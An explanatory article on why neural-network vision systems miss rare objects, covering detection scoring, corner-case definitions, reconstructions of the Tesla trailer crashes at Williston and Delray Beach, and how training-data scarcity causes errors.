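# Why neural-network vision mislabels unusual objects, and how edge cases are found and fixed

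## How a vision network labels what it sees, and what counts as an edge case

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and outputs labels for what the image shows. Cars use such networks to find vehicles and pedestrians, hospitals to find growths in scans and endoscopy video, and ecologists to sort pictures from wildlife cameras. The network learns to recognise a truck from examples rather than from written rules. Engineers collect images, annotators mark the trucks in them, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the output matches the marks as closely as possible.

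What a vision network can recognise depends heavily on what its training images contained. An edge case is an object, scene or condition so rare in the training data that the network handles it unreliably. Each one may turn up only once in years of driving, but there are so many that together they are common. Engineers call this collection the long tail.

### From pixels to a class

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across this grid. A filter three pixels wide and three high covers 27 numbers at a time. At each position the network multiplies those numbers by the filter's 27 learned weights, adds up the results, and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. The output is a new grid, called an activation map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Each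 layer has many filters, so it produces many maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to them. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each block of four.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, observe that the filters in early layers look much like edge detectors, while those in later layers look more like objects. Because each filter runs over the whole image, a truck that moves to the left produces the same response, shifted to the left. Convolution does not handle changes of scale or rotation in this way, so a network trained on thousands of pictures of upright trucks may still fail to recognize one lying on its side.

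The final layers condense the maps into one score per class. Suppose a network has three classes and gives an image the scores 2 for truck, 1 for car and 0 for bus. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

zᵢ is the score of class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. The probabilities are 0.67 for truck, 0.24 for car and 0.09 for bus. The program compares the highest probability with a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 it reports a truck, and at 0.7 it reports nothing.

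The formula always produces probabilities that sum to one, so a network whose only classes are truck, car and bus will divide the full probability among those three even when shown a camel. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, even though every class matched the image badly. A probability of 0.67 for truck therefore means only that truck fits better than the other classes on the list, and it may still fit badly.

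### Boxes, pixels and background

A street scene contains many objects, so a single label for the whole image is of little use to a car. A detector therefore outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors compute this score by multiplying the probability that the box contains any object by the probability of the class, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains. If a detector gives a strange-looking truck an object probability of 0.4 and a class probability of 0.6, the score is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.3, the program deletes the box.

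After that, the truck is background, which is anything the detector doesn't put a box around. An ordinary detector's list has no entry for "something is here, type unknown", so software that plans the car's path from this list alone gets the same input as it would for an empty road.

Detectors also learn from examples of background. Faster R-CNN, a widely used convolutional detector, starts from a large set of reference boxes spread over the image. The training program compares each one with the boxes that annotators drew, using intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A reference box normally counts as background if this figure is below 0.3 for every annotated box. Leaving an object unmarked therefore trains the detector to ignore such objects.

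Semantic segmentation works without boxes. The network gives every pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road, truck or sky, and two trucks side by side may merge into one region. No pixel stays empty, so a failure takes a different form: the pixels of a white trailer may come out as sky. During training, the standard measure of error (the loss) is an average over all N pixels,

L = −(1/N) Σₙ log pₙ

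where pₙ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of pixel n. An object 20 pixels wide and 20 high supplies about 0.02% of the terms in this average for a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels.

Many current systems use transformers, either in place of convolutional networks or combined with them. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and computes how much each patch should draw on every other patch. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving models increasingly replace convolutional networks with large pretrained vision models, partly because these cope better with unfamiliar scenes. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed design from the robotaxi company Waymo, in which convolutional networks process the camera and radar images and a transformer processes the combined data from all the sensors.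 Training still lowers an average error over examples, 50 million in Waymo's case, and a rare object still contributes little to that average. As the Waymo team added data, the error fell by less and less, which they attribute partly to driving recordings being repetitive.

The sensors in such a system measure different things:

- A camera measures the light that reaches it from the scene, so it depends on good lighting.
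- Radar emits radio waves and uses their reflections to measure the distance and speed of objects.
- Lidar emits laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has reflected off something 30 metres away.

### How engineers score a network

Engineers divide their labelled images into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they hold back to measure performance on new images. Many also keep a validation set for comparing versions of the network during development. The Waymo Open Dataset, a public benchmark, has about 158,000 frames for training and 40,000 for validation. But if the sets come from the same cities and cars, an object missing from one is likely to be missing from the others.

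Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported objects that are real. For example, suppose a detector produces six boxes on a test set with five trucks. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real truck by more than a set amount. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest score, with the precision and recall from keeping each box and all those above it.

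| Confidence score | Real truck? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports four objects, three of which are trucks, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises recall to 0.80 but cuts precision to 0.67. No threshold recovers the fifth truck, because the detector never put a box on it. Average precision combines the results at all thresholds into one number. A common method adds the precision at each correct box and divides by the number of real trucks, which gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5, or about 0.68.

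The trade-off between recall and precision can be steep. In *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of polyp detectors for colonoscopy video, a detector called RT-DETR had a recall of 0.720 but a precision of only 0.398 at a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold chosen for that model, precision rose to 0.577 and recall fell to 0.651. Lowering the threshold is therefore a poor way to catch unusual objects on its own, because it also adds false detections, and a car that braked for every weak detection would brake constantly.

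High scores can also hide edge cases. If a test set contains 1,000 trucks and two of them are overturned, missing both lowers recall by 0.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues report average precision of 87.5 and 83.1 out of 100 on the two difficulty levels of the Waymo test set, which were the best published results among comparable methods. The benchmark scores only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a detector could miss every mattress on the road without lowering its score.

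### Four kinds of edge case

Autonomous-driving researchers usually call an edge case a corner case, and they have struggled to define the term. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte et al., 2019) proposed "a non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". Later researchers catalogued examples by whether the problem lay in the pixels, the objects or the whole scene.

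Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such catalogues don't take the training data into account. One earlier work lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, but BMW and Daimler have sold automated systems that operate only in traffic jams. The 2025 paper instead calls an image a corner case if the image and its correct label together have a probability close to zero under the distribution of the training data. The same scene can therefore be a corner case for one network and routine for another, and an image stops being a corner case once engineers add it to the training set. The definition covers only what is in the training data, so the retrained network may still mislabel the image.

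The definition leaves out some dangerous situations. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car may look ordinary to the network, and the remedy is to drive more slowly near parked cars. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, likewise separates edge cases of perception from those involving road users' movements.

Schmidt and colleagues divide corner cases into semantic cases, where part of a familiar-looking image shows something new, and covariate cases, where the image contains known classes but its overall appearance has shifted. For repair, it helps to split these further into four kinds.

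The simplest edge case is an object from a class the network was not trained on. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, contains no aeroplanes, so a plane that has made an emergency landing on a road would be a semantic edge case for a network trained on it. The network could not label the plane correctly, however confident it was, because "aeroplane" is not one of the labels it can choose.

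A rare form of a known class is harder to classify as an edge case. An example is a truck trailer standing broadside across the road, the obstacle in two fatal Tesla crashes in Florida in 2016 and 2019. The 2025 paper counts "unknown derivatives of known categories" as semantic cases, but its formula requires the label to be almost absent from the training data, and "truck" is a common label. The formula fits only if the list of labels distinguishes between forms of truck, which most lists don't.

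A familiar object can also appear in a rare setting, such as a stop sign lying in the back of a pickup. The paper's table treats a known object in an unusual location mainly as a covariate case, but its text groups such scenes with the semantic cases. According to the paper, the category is ambiguous because it depends on the network. A misplaced object behaves like an unknown one if the network's output depends on where objects normally appear, but it is not a corner case at all if location makes no difference. The network might label the sign in the pickup correctly and the car might still stop for it, which would be a mistake in how the car uses the label.

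The last kind of edge case is an image degraded by light or weather, the standard example of covariate shift. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas after crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the company's Full Self-Driving software in use. NHTSA later counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. It was still requesting data from Tesla in July 2026. The alleged defect is that the software failed to detect its own degraded vision and warn the driver in time.

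Schmidt and colleagues added three densities of artificial fog to Cityscapes images and ran two segmentation networks on them. In the more accurate network, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, fell from 75.8% in the lightest fog to 73.6% in the middle density and 68.5% in the thickest. A separate statistical test for unusual images barely detected the lightest fog, scoring 67.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but scored 98.5 on the thickest. It is encouraging that the most damaging fog was also the easiest to detect, although the evidence comes from only three densities of computer-generated fog.

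An image can also contain more than one kind of edge case. The same team added fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on roads. One network's average precision at marking the obstacles fell from 55.8 in clear images to 50.1 in the thickest fog, while the other's rose from 66.6 to 69.6. How well a network handles each problem separately may not predict how well it handles both at once.

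To fix an edge case, engineers reconstruct the failure from recordings and logs, diagnose its cause, collect or create examples of what was missing, retrain the network, and check that the error is gone and no new ones have appeared. If the check fails, they return to the diagnosis.

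## Reconstructing a failure: truck trailers missed against the sky

To fix an edge case, engineers first have to find out what the network did with the images it received. Two fatal crashes in Florida, near Williston in May 2016 and in Delray Beach in March 2019, show how hard that can be. Both times, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system for speed and steering, drove under the side of a truck trailer without braking. There is little evidence for the popular explanation that the network "took the trailer for sky", which goes back to a statement Tesla issued in 2016. The Delray Beach crash happened before sunrise, so a bright sky cannot explain both crashes.

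### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway at 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph over the limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver.

The most detailed account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The board found no evidence in the car's log that the software had identified the truck. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on, but neither activated, and the cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead in the last 95 seconds before the crash. The board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined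 with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

The weather was clear, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. The sun was high behind the car and would have lit the side of the trailer facing it. In December 2016, an investigator working for NHTSA returned to the intersection with a similar sedan and a box truck to measure what each driver could have seen. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) reports that the Tesla's driver would have had the whole truck in view for about seven seconds.

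But for most of those seven seconds, the trailer was not yet across the car's lane. The truck driver said he had stopped in the median and then pulled away. NHTSA's reconstruction assumes that the truck accelerated at 0.11 g over about 25 metres, and the NTSB calculated that the car struck it 13.8 metres behind its front bumper. By these figures, the bumper crossed the car's path a little over two seconds before impact, when the car was about 75 metres away. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 68 metres to stop from 74 mph. Software that reacted only to objects already in the lane would have had to brake almost immediately to avoid the crash.

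Nobody has an image of the trailer from the car's camera. The Model S had a single forward camera, which was monochrome and one megapixel, according to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017). The car kept images only around a collision warning or an emergency braking event, eight frames at one-second intervals. At Williston there was no warning and no braking, so the car kept no frames. The images the NTSB recovered from the memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event. Even a late warning might not have saved any images of the trailer, because frames stayed in temporary memory until the end of the drive and could take more than 40 minutes to reach the card.

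### What Tesla and Mobileye said

Tesla explained the failure on June 30, 2016, in a post titled "A Tragic Loss", which WRAL TechWire reprinted. Tesla said that the software and the driver had both missed the trailer's white side because it stood "against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in The Next Web, 2016). The Drive restated this as a lack of contrast between the trailer and the sky, and most people have since understood it that way.

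The NTSB concluded that the driver was not paying attention, so his failure to brake is not evidence that the trailer was hard to see. The sentence nonetheless suggests that he and the camera missed it because of the same visual problem.

Mobileye, which supplied the vision chip, gave a different reason. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* reproduces the company's statement that automatic emergency braking was meant to prevent rear-end collisions and that the current generation did not respond to vehicles crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018.

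Within days of its first statement, Tesla replied that Autopilot was its own design and did more than Mobileye's chip alone. Since January 2016 it had braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" ahead of the car if the radar signal was consistent. Tesla described the Williston crash as a failure of two sensors, in which the trailer's high white side combined with a radar signal much like that of an overhead sign.

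The radar half of this explanation is plausible. Radar measures how fast an object approaches along the beam. A truck crossing at a right angle approaches at the car's own speed, as does a sign or a bridge. Engineers commonly filter out such returns because otherwise the car would brake for overpasses.

By late July, Tesla's engineers were still undecided about the cause of the crash. The company briefed staff of the US Senate's Commerce Committee, and two news agencies reported on the meeting, citing unnamed sources. The Associated Press's *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016) gave two theories. Either the cameras and the radar had both missed the trailer, or the cameras had missed it and the computer had dismissed the radar signal as false. The Reuters report in Fortune, *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016), described the second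 theory differently. It said the radar had detected the trailer and the braking system had discounted the detection, but it didn't mention what the camera did.

The official findings support Mobileye's account more than Tesla's first statement. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The car could brake in two ways. If the camera software classified an object as a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the normal collision functions applied. If it detected something in the path but could not classify it, the car braked only when the radar detected the object too.

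NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) notes that Mobileye's chip classified targets using a large set of images of vehicles from behind, in which the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target. An unclassified trailer then needed a radar match, but the radar was also built for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

NHTSA also drove a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track toward a realistic artificial vehicle that crossed their path. Neither car responded effectively, although both avoided most of the rear-end collisions in the same series of tests. The failure therefore did not depend on a white trailer or a bright sky. The trailer at Williston may well have been hard to distinguish from its background, but the car would probably not have stopped for a dark red one either.

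### Delray Beach, March 2019

The second crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, 27 minutes before sunrise. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling south at 69 mph when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath, killing the driver. He had switched on Autopilot's steering less than ten seconds earlier.

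This time, Tesla gave investigators about six seconds of video from the forward camera and still images from all eight cameras. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the video shows the truck crossing the highway, and an attentive driver would have seen it in time to avoid the crash. The images therefore contained enough information for a person to find the truck.

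Tesla told the board that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck". The word "consistently" suggests that the system may have detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others, which would be a different fault from labelling the whole trailer as sky. No camera detection ever matched a radar detection, and the car needed both to brake. Tesla also said it had not designed the braking and warning systems for crossing traffic.

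Poor contrast could still partly explain the failure. The car's headlights were on low beam, which sends most of the light downward, so much of the trailer's side may have been dark against a dark sky. But at least the lower edge would have been marked out by the red-and-white reflective tape that federal rules require and by the trailer's amber side lights, which worked when investigators inspected them.

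By 2019 Tesla had also replaced Mobileye's chip with its own vision software, so two different vision systems had failed on nearly the same obstacle, one in afternoon sun and the other before dawn. In both crashes, the trailer was long, plain, high off the ground and seen from the side, and the braking system was built around vehicles travelling in the same direction. These shared features seem a more likely cause than the brightness of the sky.

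### Where a trailer appears in the image

The trailer's height affects how a network processes it. Within days of the first announcement, Fortune (2016) suggested that the Williston crash had exposed a specific weakness in Autopilot. A simple camera model shows what that weakness might look like in pixels.

Suppose the camera sits 1.3 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object of width W at distance Z then has a width in the image of

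w = 1,000 × W / Z

and a point at height H above the road appears

y = 1,000 × (H − 1.3) / Z

pixels above the horizon, or below it if y is negative. The trailer at Delray Beach was 53 feet (16.15 metres) long, with its lower edge 3.6 feet (1.10 metres) above the road. Its height is not in the board's report, but Heavy Duty Trucking gives 13 feet 6 inches (4.11 metres) as the usual figure.

| Distance | Time to impact at 74 mph | Width | Height above horizon | Depth below horizon |
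|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 2.7 s | 179 pixels | 31 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 40 m | 1.2 s | 404 pixels | 70 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 20 m | 0.6 s | 808 pixels | 141 pixels | 10 pixels |

Even at 40 metres, the trailer would cover about 3% of a one-megapixel image. But 93% of its side lies above the horizon at every distance. Raising the camera to 1.5 metres lowers this share to 87%, while mounting it below 1.1 metres puts the entire side above the horizon.

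The space under the trailer may matter just as much. Looking under the middle of the trailer, a camera 90 metres away can see the road surface for another 480 metres or so. The trailer's bottom edge hides only the thin strip of road beyond that. Tesla's software checked for interruptions of the ground plane, and a trailer barely interrupts that plane between its front and rear wheels.

At Williston the car was descending a grade of about 2.15%, so at 90 metres its camera was some 3.2 metres above the road surface at the truck. Only the part of the trailer higher than the camera could have stood against the sky. NHTSA measured the trailer's lower edge at 1.03 metres. Assuming the usual trailer height, less than 30% of the side was higher than the camera at 90 metres, and a little over 60% at 40 metres. Behind the rest were the road and the land beyond it, and any trees would have hidden more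 of the sky.

However, the camera tilts down with the car, so the trailer occupied the same rows of the image as it would have on a flat road. A network that had learned to associate those rows with sky could have missed the trailer even with no sky behind it. Explanations based on contrast and on position therefore lead to different predictions for the same crash.

### How a large, plain object can go undetected

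Neither Tesla nor Mobileye has published the networks involved, so nobody outside the companies can say whether they had a "sky" class. If the networks only drew boxes around vehicles, they would have left the trailer unlabeled, as part of the background. Research on other networks suggests several ways a network might miss the side of a trailer.

A smooth white trailer against a smooth sky gives a network few edges to detect. Many filters in a network's early layers respond to changes in brightness, and the weights of such a filter add up to roughly zero. On a patch where every pixel has the same brightness c, the filter's output is c multiplied by the sum of the weights, which is also about zero. The filter therefore gives the same response inside the trailer as inside the sky, and all the useful information is at the outline, the wheels and any lettering.

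A camera can lose the edge between a white trailer and the sky when both saturate its sensor. The sensor records everything above a certain brightness as the same maximum value, which is 255 in an ordinary eight-bit image. A white trailer wall that receives 60,000 lux of sunlight and reflects 80% of it has a brightness of about 15,000 candelas per square metre. Clear sky on the side away from the sun is usually several thousand, and sunlit asphalt perhaps 2,000. If the camera sets its exposure so that asphalt comes out mid-grey, it may record both the sky and the trailer as 255.

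These figures are rough, and car cameras usually have extra dynamic range to prevent saturation. Still, they suggest that the trailer at Williston was brighter than the sky rather than lost in its glare. The camera was also monochrome, so it recorded only the brightness of the trailer and the sky, where a person would have seen white against blue. The chip could report problems such as poor contrast or sun blindness, and NHTSA's investigator found no performance anomalies. That counts slightly against saturation, though a sensor can clip in one part of an image without triggering a fault. At Delray Beach, the truck is visible in the video, so saturation by a bright sky is not a serious possibility.

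Each output of a convolutional network depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. With filters three pixels wide and no shrinking between layers, the patch is 2n + 1 pixels across after n layers, or 61 pixels after 30. But pixels near the edge of the patch have little influence, because fewer paths through the network connect them to the output. If all the weights are equal, the influence along each axis roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(2n/3) pixels. For 30 layers that is about 4.5 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the central 18 pixels.

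Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) derived this pattern in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and also found that training enlarges the effective field. In the middle of a large blank surface, a network with a small effective field has only blank pixels to use.

However, a trailer is long but not very tall, so its centre is only 17 pixels from the top and bottom edges at 90 metres, and 38 pixels at 40 metres. Practical detectors shrink their feature maps between layers, which spreads their receptive fields over a much wider area, and transformers can combine information from the whole image. A limited receptive field is therefore a weak explanation for a miss at 90 metres. It is more plausible at 20 metres, where the nearest edges are 75 pixels away, but by then braking can only reduce the force of the crash.

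**Expectations about position.** In photographs taken from a car, the road is at the bottom and the sky at the top. *Cars Can't Fly Up in the Sky* (Choi, Kim and Choo, 2020) showed that the mix of classes in street images differs greatly between horizontal bands. It used this pattern to build HANet, an add-on that strengthens or weakens a network's features according to their height in the image. HANet improved several segmentation networks on two street datasets.

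Networks can learn such expectations without an add-on. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, but most networks surround the image with a border of zeros. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) showed in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that this border helps a network work out where a feature lies in the image.

The effect of a position prior can be written as

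odds of truck to sky = (odds given position) × (how much better the pixels fit a truck than sky)

Suppose that in the rows just above the horizon, the training images contained 200 sky pixels for every truck pixel, and that a smooth, pale patch fits a trailer four times as well as it fits sky. The odds of truck to sky are then 4 to 200, so the network gives truck a probability of about 2%. If a row of wheels and a sharp lower edge made the patch fit a trailer 1,000 times as well as sky, the probability would be 83%. These invented numbers show why position has the most influence where the pixels carry the least information. On ordinary scenes, the same positional prior improves accuracy, which is why HANet works.

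If a position prior contributed to either crash, it probably did so in combination with the trailer's unfamiliar shape. Position alone cannot explain the misses, because the back of an ordinary truck rises just as far above the horizon and networks detect those constantly. From behind, a truck at 90 metres is about 29 pixels wide, with wheels, lights and a shadow on the road directly below. The trailer's side is six times as wide and has open road under most of it.

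**Poor distance estimates.** A car can also try to detect an obstacle by measuring distance, whatever the object's class. One method compares two images taken from slightly different positions and finds how far each patch has shifted. For a shift d, the mismatch is

E(d) = Σₓ (I₁(x) − I₂(x + d))²

where I₁ and I₂ are the brightness values in the two images. On a perfectly uniform surface every shift gives a mismatch of zero, so the images provide no distance for the middle of the trailer. Software has to fill it in from the edges, and the edges move slowly at first. At 90 metres and 74 mph, the top edge shifts by about 0.4 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second, and the bottom edge by about 0.03.

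Other networks estimate distance from a single image. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested four, and all of them ignored the apparent size of familiar objects and relied on where an object sits vertically in the image. This usually works, because most obstacles stand on the road, and the lower in the image an object meets the road, the closer it is. An object that meets the road y pixels below the horizon is 1,000 × 1.3 / y metres away.

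This rule greatly overestimates the distance to a trailer when applied to its bottom edge. At 90 metres, the edge appears just over two pixels below the horizon, so the formula puts the trailer about 580 metres away. At 40 metres, it gives about 260. A network could therefore outline the trailer perfectly and still place it far beyond braking range. No one has shown that Tesla's software estimated distance this way, but the error doesn't depend on lighting, so it could have occurred in both crashes.

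### An overturned truck and two painted walls

A crash in Taiwan helps to separate the effect of the trailer from the effect of the sky. On June 1, 2020, a Tesla Model 3 hit a box truck lying on its side on a freeway near Chiayi. A traffic camera filmed the car heading straight for the truck's pale roof, with smoke coming from its tyres just before impact. The driver, who was not seriously hurt, told police that he had Autopilot on and had braked when he noticed the truck, but too late to stop.

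The roof was plain and light in colour, like the trailer at Williston, but this truck was stationary and lay on the road with no gap underneath. If the box was 2.4 metres wide, it stood 2.4 metres high on its side, and more than half of the visible surface was below the horizon of a camera at 1.3 metres. The unusual view of the truck, or the way radar systems filter out stationary objects, explains this crash better than a learned expectation of sky does. No public investigation has released the car's logs, and the evidence that Autopilot was on comes from the driver.

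In March 2025 the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober tested a different kind of deception by driving a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot at a large foam wall painted to look like the road behind it. The car went through the wall, while a second vehicle fitted with lidar stopped. Viewers objected that Rober had used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced software.

Another YouTube presenter, Kyle Paul, then repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and cameras did not react to the wall, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 detected it and stopped. Both cars relied on cameras alone, so the newer system must have found some visual difference between the wall and a real road.

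A painted scene differs from a real road in ways a network could detect. It has plenty of texture, unlike a blank trailer, but all of it lies at one distance. When a car is 50 metres from the wall and approaching at 40 mph, everything on the wall grows in the image at about 36% per second, including painted hills that would barely change in size if they were real. The wall also has edges and casts a shadow. A network that recognises a road mainly by its appearance in single frames could miss these cues, whereas one that compares frames over time might pick them up.

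The replication doesn't show which change caused the different result. The two vehicles had different cameras, computers, software versions and body heights, and small differences in light or approach could also have affected the outcome. To isolate the effect of the hardware, Paul would have needed to run the same software on both vehicles or change one component at a time.

The number of runs matters as well. A single failure proves that a car can fail under those conditions, but a single success says very little about how often it will succeed. If a car stops in all n of n independent runs, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that result at the 95% level satisfies

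(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a car stops in a single test run, its failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Three successful stops in a row lower that limit to 63%, and it takes 59 to lower it to 5%. Even then, the result applies only to the painted wall used in the test. Few drivers will ever meet a painted wall, and a car that stops for one may still miss a trailer.

### Records and image edits that would settle the question

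Most of the uncertainty about Williston and Delray Beach comes from missing or unpublished records. The most useful would be the original camera frames with their exposure settings, because they would show whether the sensor had clipped. The second most useful would be the network's complete output, including boxes that scored too low for the car to act on. A truck box around the trailer with a score of 0.25, for example, would mean that the network had partly recognised it and that the threshold was part of the problem. A segmentation map, if the software produced one, would show whether the network had labelled the trailer's pixels as sky.

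Investigators would also need the unfiltered radar returns and a log of which camera and radar detections the software had tried to match. With these, they could distinguish between the two theories Tesla gave the Senate staff. All of these records should have timestamps, which the images recovered at Williston lacked.

With the original frames and the same version of the network, engineers can also edit the image. They change one property of the trailer, run the network again and compare the scores. Tesla could have made the following edits to the Delray Beach video.

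| Edit | What it suggests if the network now detects the trailer |
|---|---|
| Recolour the trailer to stand out from its background | Contrast was too low |
| Add seams, panels or lettering to the side | The surface had too little texture |
| Move the trailer down the image, with its original background around it | The network expected sky or background in those rows |
| Shrink the whole image by half | The receptive field was too small for the trailer |
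| Extend the side down to the road | The network needed visible contact with the ground |
| Replace the side with the rear of a truck, equally bright and in the same place | The network had not learned the side view |

The third edit includes the background because if engineers moved a pale trailer down onto dark asphalt without it, they would change the contrast as well as the position, and either could improve the score. Shrinking the image has a similar weakness because it also makes the trailer look farther away. If the score changed, engineers would need a second test to confirm the cause.

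Editing an image can itself change the network's score, because the network may react to the unnatural border around a pasted object. As a control, engineers can cut out the trailer and paste it back unchanged. Any change in the score then comes from the pasting. They should also make the same edits to trucks the network already detects, to learn how much its scores normally vary. They should apply each change in small steps, because a score that climbs steadily as the trailer darkens is better evidence than one that jumps at a single shade.

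Some factors may cause a miss only in combination. A network might detect a plain trailer low in the image and a lettered one high up, yet miss a trailer that is both plain and high. Testing all four combinations of plain or lettered and high or low would reveal this, while testing each change separately could mislead. Engineers could not test saturation by editing the image, because editing cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded. They would have to photograph a similar trailer in similar light at several exposures.

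The last step is to feed the improved detections into the rest of the driving software. If the network now detects the truck with high confidence but the car still does not brake because the radar data does not confirm the detection, retraining the network would not have prevented the crash.

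## Finding which gap in the training data caused the error

If the logs show that the network missed an object, engineers need to find out why, because different causes need different fixes. A shortage of examples is often only part of the cause, though it is the usual guess. The training set may contain thousands of trailers but almost none seen from the side, or it may contain side views that the annotators forgot to label. The camera may also have recorded so little of the trailer that no amount of training would have helped.

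### How scarcity produces errors

Training lowers an average error by changing each weight a little at a time. With softmax and the standard loss, one example changes the score of class k by an amount proportional to

yₖ − pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the network gave to class k, and yₖ is 1 if the example belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't. A trailer therefore raises the trailer score by at most 1, and every other example lowers it by pₖ.

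Suppose only one of 10,000 image regions contains a trailer, and a half-trained network gives every region a 1% probability of "trailer". The other 9,999 regions lower the trailer score by about 100 in total, and the trailer raises it by 0.99. The last layer adds a constant to each class score, and the constant for "trailer" keeps falling until the average probability of "trailer" matches its share of the data, one in 10,000. The network thus learns the class frequencies from the training examples alone.

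This pressure is weaker on other weights. A weight multiplies a feature, and how much training changes the weight also depends on how strongly the feature is present. If only trailers had a certain feature, the other 9,999 regions would not change its weight. A rare object that looks distinctive should therefore be easier to learn than one that resembles common objects, as the plain side of a trailer resembles walls, vans and overcast sky.

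Bayes' rule gives the effect on a single prediction:

P(trailer | pixels) = Lπ / (Lπ + 1 − π)

Here π is the share of training frames in which a trailer fills the region, and L is how many times better the pixels fit a trailer than anything else. If π is 1 in 10,000 and L is 100, the probability of a trailer is 0.99%. With the same π, L would have to be about 10,000 for the probability to reach 50%. If trailers filled that region in 1 in 100 training frames, the same pixels would give a probability of about 50%.

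If the road resembles the training data, the 1% is correct, since 99 out of 100 such patches really are something else. The error comes from applying a threshold of 0.5, which treats a missed trailer and a false detection as equally bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, braking is the better choice above a probability of about 0.1%, provided that the network's low scores are accurate. Engineers can also correct for class frequency during training, for instance by showing the network rare classes more often.

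### Cars, trailers and bicycles in nuScenes

Much of the research on rare road objects uses nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) counts the boxes in the nuScenes training set and describes the lidar detector that won the 2019 nuScenes contest. The table compares that detector with *DGFusion* (2025), which combines lidar and cameras. The scores are average precision out of 100.

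| Class | Training boxes | 2019 winner, test set | *DGFusion*, test set | *DGFusion*, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 413,318 | 81.1 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Truck | 72,815 | 48.5 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Trailer | 20,701 | 42.9 | 64.5 | 43.2 |
| Bus | 13,163 | 54.9 | 71.0 | 76.4 |
| Construction vehicle | 11,993 | 10.5 | 40.1 | 30.7 |
| Bicycle | 9,478 | 22.3 | 52.4 | 66.3 |

The rarer classes have improved most since 2019, but construction vehicles still score less than half as well as cars.

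The number of boxes overstates how many different objects they show. According to *nuScenes* (2019), each scene lasts 20 seconds and annotators marked every object twice a second, so one trailer can account for 40 boxes. The 20,701 trailer boxes might show only about 500 different trailers. The nuScenes team also picked scenes by hand, partly because they contained rare classes. Trailers appear in 26% of the training samples, which is probably more often than on an ordinary drive.

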